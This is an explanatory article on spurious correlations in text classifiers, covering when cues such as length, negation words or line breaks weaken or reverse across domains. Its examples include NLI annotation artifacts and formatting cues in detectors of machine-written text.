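# Spurious correlations in text classifiers: cues that reverse in new domains, and how to detect them

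## What is a spurious cue, and what happens when it reverses?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and websites use them to flag abusive comments. To train most classifiers, developers collect texts whose labels they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. A classifier trained this way can come to depend on a property that happens to accompany a label, such as the length of the text. It then scores well until it is used on texts in which that property accompanies a different label.

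Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe the usual text classifier as one function that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and another that turns the numbers into a label. In the simplest version, the numbers are word counts, and every word in the vocabulary has a weight. The classifier multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds the products to get a sum s, and converts s into the probability of the positive label with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Words with positive weights raise this probability, and words with negative weights lower it. In larger neural models, a network computes the numbers from the whole sentence, but the last step is often still a weighted sum.

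Training means choosing the weights. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, which is larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Standard training looks for the weights that make the average penalty over all the training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label and f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula accounts only for how much a property helps to predict the label in the pooled examples, not for why the property goes with the label.

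### Cues, domains and groups

A cue is any measurable property of a text that a classifier could use to predict the label. Papers also call cues features, shortcuts, artifacts or biases. A cue can be a single word, the number of line breaks or the variety of the vocabulary. It need not carry much meaning. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* that stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") predict the class significantly better than chance on their own.

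A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, so the link can fail in other data. When Wang and Culotta fitted a word-count classifier to sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" and "enjoyable" received large positive weights. So did "spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. The surname "seagal" received a larger negative weight than "failure". The name of a director or an actor does not make a review favourable or unfavourable. Negative reviews of a bad Spielberg film would also mention him, and the positive weight on his name would then push the classifier towards the wrong label.

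*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts more broadly, with any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label. Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious, but the examples below do not depend on the choice of definition.

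A domain, which some papers call an environment, is a source or type of text, such as film reviews or paper abstracts, with its own relation between cues and labels. An in-distribution test measures accuracy on held-out texts from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses texts from a different source. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes spurious correlations as those that hold in the source domain but not in the target domain.

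Accuracy over a whole test set can hide large differences within it, so researchers also divide the examples into groups, each with one label and one cue value. The Spielberg cue gives four groups: favourable and unfavourable sentences, each with or without the name. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava divide a dataset of online comments by two labels (toxic or not) and eight demographic identities that a comment may mention, and report the lowest accuracy among the sixteen groups.

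AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier ranks texts. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank negatives above positives.

### When a cue weakens, disappears or reverses

In a task with two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time. Let q be the share of texts in which the cue points to the correct label, and suppose q is well above 0.5 in training. In a new domain, the cue may weaken, with q falling but staying above 0.5. It may disappear, either because q drops to 0.5 and the cue becomes noise, or because the new texts do not contain it. Or it may reverse, with q falling below 0.5, so that the cue goes with the opposite label more often than not.

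Only reversal can push accuracy below chance, and a little arithmetic explains why. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on texts where the cue points the right way and C its accuracy where the cue points the wrong way. Then:

accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × C

For a classifier that relies on the cue, A is larger than C. At q = 0.5, accuracy is the plain average of A and C, which is at least 50% as long as the rest of the classifier's evidence is not misleading. Raising q above 0.5 puts more weight on A and so increases accuracy. Accuracy can therefore fall below 50% only if the cue reverses in the new domain, which puts more weight on C.

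Reversing a spurious cue does not always make a classifier worse than guessing. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman tied to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. Their standard classifier then scored 87.0% on reviews where the name agreed with the label, 75.9% on reviews without an inserted name and 57.4% on reviews where the name was misleading. Even if this cue reversed completely, the classifier would still do somewhat better than guessing, because it also uses the other words in the review.

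This argument assumes balanced labels. If four fifths of the texts in a new domain are negative and a classifier labels every text positive, perhaps because all the new texts are long, its accuracy is 20% even though no cue has reversed. AUROC helps distinguish this case from a reversal because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts, not on the cut-off between the two labels.

### A worked example

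Suppose a task has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and the intended signal, such as the opinion the words express, predicts the correct label 80% of the time in every domain. In the training data, long texts tend to be positive and short texts negative, and length predicts the correct label 90% of the time. The intended signal and the length cue are independent given the label.

The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds, where each one's log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong. Length gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the signal gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If a text is long but its words sound negative, the sum is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 in favour of positive, or a probability of about 69%. Because length has the larger weight, the best rule follows it whenever the two conflict.

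Out of 1,000 training texts, length and the signal are both right in 720 and both wrong in 20. Only length is right in 180, and only the signal is right in 80. A rule that follows length gets 720 + 180 = 900 texts right, while a rule that follows the signal gets 720 + 80 = 800, so standard training will tend to favor length.

Since the length rule always wins the conflicts, its accuracy equals the rate at which length agrees with the label. It is 90% in training and 50% in a domain where length is uninformative. Where length agrees only 10% of the time, it is 10%, although the signal is as good there as it ever was. (If the cue were a marker word that the new texts simply lacked, the rule would fall back on the signal and score 80%.)

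If length instead agrees with the label only 70% of the time in training, its weight drops to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, less than the signal's 1.39. The best rule then follows the signal whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy is 80% in every domain.

| Length agrees with the label in the test domain | Accuracy after training at 90% agreement | Accuracy after training at 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
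| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

The rule switches abruptly from the signal to length. When length agrees with the label in 79% of training examples, the rule follows the signal and scores 80% both in training and after the reversal. At 81% agreement, it follows length, scoring 81% in training but only 10% after the reversal. Real classifiers shift more gradually because real texts contain many cues of varying strength, but the toy case shows how small a difference in the training data can matter.

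After training at 90% agreement, the classifier labels every long text positive and every short text negative, so it gets every short positive and every long negative text wrong. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, even on the training data, where its average accuracy is 90%. Its AUROC is 0.95 in training, 0.65 where length is uninformative and 0.15 after the reversal. The 0.65 is better than guessing because the signal still sorts texts of equal length correctly.

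For the classifier trained at 70% agreement, accuracy stays at 80%, but AUROC falls from 0.86 in training to 0.67 in the domain where length agrees 10% of the time. The classifier still gives length some weight, not enough to change its answers but enough to distort its confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a similar case with a squared loss. In training, the signal is right 90% of the time and the cue 75% to 80% of the time. When the cue is right only 10% of the time, the yes-or-no predictions do not change, but the loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. A rule that ignores the cue has a loss of 0.18 throughout.

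### The same design with real data

The 90-to-10 flip follows an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, who trained classifiers to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. The standard classifier scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier scored about 73% in both training and testing when all the images were grey. Kamath and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this task, in which standard training produces a rule that follows the colour and is wrong 90% of the time after the flip.

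Choe, Ham and Park (2020) applied the same design to text in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They replaced the closing punctuation of sentences from a standard sentiment dataset with a full stop or an exclamation mark, chosen according to the label. As before, the cue matched the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training sets and 10% in the reversed test set, and a quarter of the labels were flipped. A simple classifier based on averaged word vectors scored 71.2% and 81.8% on held-out sentences that resembled the two training sets, but 30.4% on sentences with the punctuation reversed. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 52.2%, and a classifier trained without the added punctuation scored 61.5%. The drop is smaller than in the worked example, where the rule always follows the cue. Punctuation alone would have scored 80% and 90% on the two held-out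 sets, so this classifier evidently gave it less weight than the best rule would.

Grunenwald and colleagues got a more extreme result when they classified Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful and inserted words tied to each label throughout the text. Accuracy was 81.4% in-distribution and 11.7% when the inserted words always matched the wrong label. When they linked cue and label in other ways on the same task, complete reversal left accuracy at 50.1% and 54.4%, a large drop but not below chance. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the cue and chose how far to reverse it, so the results show that a reversal can do this much damage, but not how often reversals happen outside the laboratory.

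### Why an ordinary test does not catch it

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their data and setting part of it aside. The cue then agrees with the label at the same rate in both parts. Wang and Culotta point out that a spurious correlation that holds in both often doesn't reduce measured accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling destroys useful information. If the data came from several sources, the strength of a spurious cue may have varied between them, and that variation could have exposed it, but mixing the sources leaves only the cue's average strength.

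The test also gives the higher score to the classifier that uses the cue. In the worked example, the length rule scores 90% on held-out data and the signal rule scores 80%, so a developer would reasonably pick the length rule, which fails when the cue reverses. The punctuation experiment shows the same pattern. The classifier with access to the cue beat the one without it by 12.5 and 16 percentage points on the two in-distribution test sets, but lost by 31 points on the reversed set. More test data from the same source would measure the cue's advantage more precisely without revealing that it can reverse.

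Testing on texts from another source reveals reliance on a spurious cue only if the cue behaves differently there. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks contain no harmful shift in such cues, which would explain why models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually do better on them too. Averaging over a mixed test set can also hide the failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They found some, and these at times covered more than half of the out-of-distribution examples.

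## How do spurious cues get into text data, and which correlations count as spurious?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the cue. In ordinary datasets, cues get in through the way people write, collect and label texts. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three routes and simulate each in experiments. The label can leave an extra trace in the text, a hidden common cause can affect both the label and the text, or the selection of examples can create a correlation between them. The route determines what has to change before the cue weakens or reverses.

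### Three routes into the data

Sometimes dataset builders choose a label first and then ask workers to write text that fits it. For example, workers asked to write a sentence that contradicts another one often use "not" or "nobody". These words then become correlated with contradiction in the data, even though the instructions didn't ask for negation. Because this correlation depends on the writers' habits, it can change when other people write the texts, when the instructions change, or when the texts come from a source where nobody writes to fit a label.

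A cue can also correlate with a label because the two share a common cause. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier that predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful. Books may get more favourable reviews than clothing, and people who buy books may also be more likely to click "helpful". Favourable wording then correlates with helpfulness because both depend on the product type. Wang and Culotta describe a similar link in online comments, where the names of ethnic groups correlate with the toxic label because those groups are frequent targets of harassment.

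A link of this kind can reverse without any change in how people judge a review. Suppose 80% of book reviews are favourable and 80% are helpful, while for clothing both figures are 40%. Suppose also that within each product type, favourable reviews are no more likely to be helpful than unfavourable ones. On a site with equal numbers of book and clothing reviews, 67% of favourable reviews are helpful, compared with 50% of unfavourable ones. A second site has equal numbers of clothing and electronics reviews, and 20% of its electronics reviews are favourable and 80% are helpful. There, 53% of favourable reviews are helpful, compared with 63% of unfavourable ones. The cue has reversed, although 60% of reviews are helpful on both sites. Changing the ratio of books to clothing on the first site would change the strength of the link but not its direction, because book reviews would still be more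 often favourable and more often helpful than clothing reviews.

Selection can create a correlation that does not exist in the full population. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose a catalogue has 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, and half of each are good. If all the comedies pass the threshold but only the 50 good horror films do, every horror film in the training data is good, compared with half the comedies. A classifier may then learn to predict a high rating from horror vocabulary. That vocabulary does not predict ratings in the whole catalogue, and it is misleading for a list of notoriously bad horror films.

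Veitch and colleagues assume that causal relations, such as the effect of a writer's opinion on the text, stay the same in new domains, while the part of the link between cue and label that comes from a common cause or from selection can vary. They tested this on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as the cue and helpfulness as the label. They set the cut-off for "helpful" separately for high and low ratings, so that the rating matched the label (high with "helpful", low with "unhelpful") in only 30% of training cases. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, lost accuracy as that share rose in the test data, and at 80% it did worse than chance. The wording of the reviews is natural, but the researchers set the strength of the link themselves.

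### What crowdworkers' habits did to natural language inference

The best-known unintended cues come from natural language inference. In this task, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

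A hypothesis on its own should not reveal its label, because the label describes its relation to the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the genres it was trained on and 52.3% on new genres, against about 35% for the most common label. The cues worked almost as well on new genres, which makes sense if they came from the writing task and not from the subject matter.

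Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" correlated with entailment, probably because workers replaced a specific word in the premise with a broader one. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose, so "because" was more common in them. The word "cat" correlated with contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect this is because many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs.

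Hypothesis length was also a cue in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Each label made up roughly a third of the dataset, but half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have produced some entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

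The instructions may have spread some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick. The first contains two of the words that best predict entailment, and the second adds a purpose. Hiring more workers averages out individual quirks, but not habits they all picked up from the same example.

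To see how much the cues helped full systems, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. The gap supports this but does not prove it, since the hard examples may also be more difficult or more ambiguous in other ways.

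Discarding the easy examples can reverse a cue instead of removing it. The word "no" was originally a sign of contradiction because the label led to its use. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes evidence against contradiction.

### Is a cue spurious if changing it leaves the label alone?

Spurious correlations are harder to define in general than to recognise in examples like these. Veitch and colleagues start from a property Z that, in the analyst's judgement, should not influence the prediction. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, if favourable wording should not affect predicted helpfulness, replacing "Great shoes!"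 with "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

Nobody can observe the review that the same customer would have written in another mood, but an invariant classifier's predictions must follow certain patterns in ordinary data. If the text leads to the label, as when readers vote on a review, and a common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must have the same distribution for every value of Z. If the label leads to the text, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the review, the distributions must match only among texts with the same label. These two conditions generally conflict. When Z is correlated with the label, a classifier that predicts the label well will tend to give different predictions for different values of Z, even if it ignores Z. An analyst therefore needs to know how the data arose before testing for invariance, and passing the test does not guarantee that the classifier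 is invariant.

The main objection to invariance is that it can discard useful evidence, as Veitch and colleagues themselves show. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. Enthusiasm then affects helpfulness partly through the review's content, and a classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore that content even if it would improve predictions in every domain. They call a link purely spurious when no such content exists, that is, when the label depends on the text only through the parts that the cue Z does not affect, once Z is known. In that case, and under some further conditions, the best invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance across domains. In their account, whether an ordinary link is spurious remains a judgement about the particular use.

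### Should any single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that requires no such judgement. They argue that in a task that tests language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, each should be equally likely given any single word. Their first premise is that meaning comes from combinations of words. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and does not decide on that word alone. Their second premise is that a dataset should measure this competence, so it should not reward a system that lacks it.

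They model human bias as a process of rejection. Imagine someone who draws texts from a perfectly balanced pool and, whenever "amazing" appears in a negative text, discards that text with probability r and draws again. The share of "amazing" texts that are positive becomes

1/(2 − r)

which is 50% for r = 0, 67% for r = 0.5 and 91% for r = 0.9. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the skew easier to detect, so a larger dataset will show more words with a statistically significant link to a label. In SNLI, the words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to the neutral label were "for" and "to".

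Such mild correlations appear to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave trained inference models one-word inputs. For each SNLI label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to that label against the 50 with the weakest. On average, the models gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. In a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

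Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument also applies to combinations of words. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. But a model can still memorise that "very good" means positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would remove this cue, but it would also leave nothing to learn from these examples. In general, if no combination of words up to the length of the longest text predicts the label, the dataset contains no signal.

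They also question whether balance is desirable. When a text leaves out context, readers rely on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. Removing every such default from a dataset would discourage models from learning assumptions that people use all the time. Gardner and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. Their standard therefore suits a test of understanding better than a working classifier.

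### Do the two standards pick out the same cues?

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the single-word standard with the causal one in a toy language. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious", and the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the subject correlates with the sentiment. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, and a sentence about sushi with probability (1 − α)/2. If α is 0.8, "pizza" predicts a positive label correctly 90% of the time, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the label. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α could be −0.8, and the same cue would be wrong 90% of the time.

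The standards also disagree when a word passes the single-word test but changing it flips the label. Suppose half the sentences with each label have a negated verb, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" then predicts the sentiment on its own, so both pass the test, but changing either one flips the sentiment. This balance is very unlikely in real language, and Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be correlated with the label to some extent. He recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label even though replacing them would not change the label.

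Eisenstein expects words like "pizza" to fail as cues in new domains, because feelings about pizza vary from one group to another, whereas the meaning of "delicious" is much the same everywhere. But a word can become a misleading cue even if its meaning stays the same. In the toy language, 90% of sentences with "delicious" are positive if 10% of sentences with each label are negated, but only 40% are positive if 60% are negated. Few real sources use negation that often, but the example shows that a cue can reverse even when it has a causal role. Eisenstein also recognises that the frequency of negation varies between datasets, and he holds that nobody can usefully define spuriousness without knowing the task.

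### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. Some features, such as a director's name, are irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, and a good classifier should ignore them. Others, such as the word "not" in an inference example, often decide the answer, but only together with the words around them, so a good classifier must use them without relying on them alone.

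Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish irrelevant cues from cues such as "not". The probability of necessity is how often, among texts that contain a word and have a given label, the label would change if another fitting word replaced that word. The probability of sufficiency is how often, among texts that lack the word and have a different label, adding the word would produce the given label. An irrelevant cue scores low on both, while a cue such as "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. They define the spuriousness of a cue as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that, strictly applied, this definition makes practically every word somewhat spurious.

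In an experiment with MultiNLI, breaking the correlation between a cue and the label was enough for a model to perform similarly with and without the cue when the cue was irrelevant to the label, but not when it was necessary for predicting the label. Researchers trained a language model on one group of examples, with the labels balanced, and tested it on the other group. When the groups differed only in whether the hypothesis ended with an inserted "!!", accuracy was similar on both. When they differed in how many words the hypothesis shared with the premise, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not been correlated with the label in training. Entailments with few shared words often require knowledge that the model does not learn from high-overlap examples, such as that northern Canada is cold.

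Both probabilities in this scheme are averages over contexts, so they can hide exceptions. A film title is usually irrelevant, but in a review that calls a film as good as "Titanic", the title carries the opinion. Estimating the averages also requires people to judge the altered texts. Another problem is that redundancy could make a word like "excellent" look as irrelevant as a director's name on both measures. Replacing it in a long, glowing review would rarely change the overall verdict, and adding it to a long, hostile review would rarely make that review positive.

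### Four test cases

Four words show where the definitions agree and where they separate.

| Cue | Spurious under the single-word standard? | Can changing the word alone change the correct label? | What can happen in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in film reviews | Yes | Hardly ever | Reverses in reviews of a bad Spielberg film; disappears outside film reviews |
| "not" in inference | Yes | Often | Changes with the habits of whoever writes the hypotheses |
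| "excellent" in sentiment | Yes | Often in a sentence, seldom in a long review | Usually holds, but fails under negation or sarcasm |
| "unpredictable" in product reviews | Yes within one product type, perhaps not in a mixture | Often in a sentence | Reverses between films and cars |

Few would dispute that "Spielberg" is a spurious cue. Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, it would help to determine the label, and they had people sort words on that basis. Two annotators agreed on 96% of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, instead look for words that matter to a model on one dataset but not on another. This method catches "Spielberg", which is of little use in restaurant reviews, but it also catches genuine words like "delicious", which is of little use in film reviews.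 They acknowledge the problem and add a second check with synonyms. A difference in importance between datasets is therefore poor evidence that a word is spurious, because the word may just be rare in one of them rather than misleading.

The word "not" correlates with contradiction partly because its meaning affects whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise, and partly because crowdworkers tend to use it when they write contradictions. Their habit makes the correlation stronger than the meaning requires, and only that extra strength depends on who wrote the data. Neither the single-word standard nor invariance separates these two causes, and Eisenstein points out that neither gives a reason to distrust a negation more than an adjective.

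The single-word standard departs furthest from what a working classifier needs in the case of "excellent". In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney built a review classifier on the word without training it on labelled reviews. It scored two-word phrases by how much more strongly they were associated with "excellent" than with "poor" on web pages, then averaged the scores in each review. On 410 reviews of cars, banks, films and travel destinations, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "recommended". The word's associations were a useful guide in several domains, but accuracy ranged from 84% for cars to 66% for films.

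A cue can be liable to reverse in a new domain without being spurious. Turney observes that "unpredictable" may be praise in "unpredictable plot" and criticism in "unpredictable steering", though he offers this as an illustration and did not measure a reversal. In both phrases the word helps to express the opinion that the label records, so it is not spurious in the sense that "Spielberg" is. A classifier that learned a positive weight for it from film reviews would still misjudge car reviews. Balance in a pooled dataset would not expose this risk. If 80% of the film reviews and 20% of the car reviews that contain the word were positive, an equal mixture of the two would be 50% positive, and the word would pass the single-word test.

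A classifier can ignore "Spielberg" without losing anything essential, but deleting "unpredictable" would discard real evidence. Turney kept the adjective and paired it with a neighbouring word, though he noted that he had not shown that accurate classification requires such pairs. The pairs also did not always supply enough context. For example, "more evil" scored strongly negative in a five-star review of *The Matrix* whose author was praising the villain.

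## Do length, formatting and vocabulary cues really reverse in new domains?

Even crude cues such as stop words or text length can help predict a label, as Liusie and colleagues and the SNLI data showed. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) warned in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks for Transformer Encoder Models* that a neural classifier can use length instead of content whenever the classes differ in length. Testing whether such cues also change direction requires several datasets with the same labels.

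Detectors of machine-written text are the best-documented case. Researchers have built many datasets labeled "human" and "machine" from different kinds of writing, so the same cue can be tracked across them.

### Length and lexical diversity

Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The sentence "The film was slow and the ending was dull" has nine words, seven of them distinct, so its ratio is 7/9, or 0.78. "The acting was good but the music was loud" also has a ratio of 7/9. Together, the two sentences have a ratio of 12/18, or 0.67, although the writing is no less varied. Repeating "the" and "was" adds to the total but not to the number of distinct words. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer because every writer has to reuse common words.

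The moving-average type-token ratio, which Covington and McFall proposed in 2010, removes most of this effect. It calculates the ratio in a fixed-length window, slides the window forward one word at a time and averages the results. With a nine-word window, every window in the two-sentence example contains seven distinct words, so the average stays at 0.78. Researchers use longer windows in practice.

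Many studies still use measures that depend on length. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) includes the plain type-token ratio among its features, along with the share of distinct words that occur only once. If the machine texts in a dataset are shorter than the human ones, their type-token ratio will tend to be higher even if both kinds of text repeat words at the same rate. A classifier that uses the ratio then partly learns length, and the cue can reverse in a dataset where the machine texts are longer.

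Relative length does change from one dataset to another. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents from six published resources. Each collection contains human documents and documents that a language model wrote from a title or prompt. Five of them illustrate the point:

| Collection | Median words, human | Median words, machine | AUROC from length alone |
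|---|---|---|---|
| M4, peer reviews | 2,173 | 1,026 | 0.780 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 197 | 238 | 0.541 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 423 | 237 | 0.777 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 156 | 131 | 0.669 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 153 | 164 | 0.596 |

Machine reviews are about half as long as human ones in M4 but slightly longer in SemEval-2024, which descends from M4. ChatGPT wrote the machine abstracts in both CHEAT and GPABench2, yet they are shorter than the human abstracts in one and longer in the other. A rule that labels longer texts as human would therefore work fairly well on the M4 reviews and probably do slightly worse than guessing on those in SemEval-2024, though Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not test such a rule across collections. Length separates the classes only weakly where the machine texts are longer, so this reversal would be mild.

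### Line breaks and double spaces

Formatting gave much stronger cues. To test how well a classifier can do without knowing any of the words, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as document length, type-token ratio and the rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks. They scored this surface probe by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given the label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that are given the label).

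The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 across the ten collections. On the three collections of arXiv abstracts, it scored at least 0.951, while the best of three standard detectors reached 0.868. Line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes accounted for most of this performance. Alone, these four formatting features gave AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.997 on the arXiv abstracts.

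The cause was how the dataset builders collected the texts. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters. The generated abstracts came from the models' interfaces mostly as unbroken blocks. In the M4 and SemEval-2024 collections, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the generated abstracts. Labeling a text human if it contains a double space is therefore 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 abstracts.

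The double-space cue had almost disappeared from the next release in the same family. In the COLING-2025 abstracts, 4.3% of human texts and 6.8% of machine texts contain a double space. On equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same rule would be right about 49% of the time.

Line breaks did reverse. Take the rule that a document with a line break is human, and suppose each collection has equal numbers of human and machine texts:

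| Collection | Human texts with line breaks | Machine texts with line breaks | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, abstracts | 100% | 53% | 73% |
| COLING-2025, abstracts | 91% | 26% | 82% |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0% | 24% | 38% |

This cue was already in the data, whereas researchers planted the punctuation and names in the earlier experiments and chose how far to reverse them. The effect also occurs in a real detector, not only in hypothetical rules. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the formatting of machine texts, one public detector's output shifted in opposite directions on the arXiv abstracts and on IDMGSP. The reversal reflects a difference in file processing, though, so it is not evidence of how people or models write.

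### Why a score of 0.995 became 0.333

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on each collection and tested it on the others. After training on arXiv abstracts, it scored 0.995 to 0.997 on held-out texts from the same collection, but 0.333 on each of four benchmarks that they class as free of formatting cues.

A classifier gets that number on a balanced test set by giving every text the same label. The chosen label has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. The other label has an F1 of 0, so the average is 0.333, even though accuracy is 50%, no worse than chance. The cue had disappeared rather than reversed. Without wrapped lines or double spaces, every document presumably resembled the machine texts from training.

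One of the four "clean" benchmarks does not quite fit this explanation. Only three of the ten collections have formatting scores close to chance, so the fourth is probably IDMGSP, where line breaks are associated with machine text. If RoBERTa had learned to treat any line break as human, it would have labelled some of those machine introductions human and scored below 0.333. It may instead have learned the regular line wrapping of the abstracts, which differs from occasional paragraph breaks.

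A strong formatting cue did not by itself predict poor transfer. Across the ten collections, the rank correlation between the formatting features' AUROC and the detectors' loss on other collections was −0.24 (p = 0.51). Ten collections are too few to rule out a link, but probing a dataset's surface features evidently can't replace testing on new data.

### The tokenizer decides who can see the cue

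Some models could not have learned this cue because their tokenizer, the program that splits text into units (tokens) for the model, discards it. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. The tokenizer for DeBERTa-v3, another pretrained model, drops line breaks and collapses runs of spaces, so a wrapped abstract and an unwrapped copy produce the same sequence of tokens.

RoBERTa scored much higher than DeBERTa on the arXiv text. The scores were 0.996 and 0.687 on the M4 abstracts, 0.997 and 0.711 on SemEval-2024, and 0.995 and 0.773 on COLING-2025. Without its formatting features, the surface probe scored 0.729 to 0.752, similar to DeBERTa. A leaderboard would rank RoBERTa far ahead, mostly because it has access to the line breaks.

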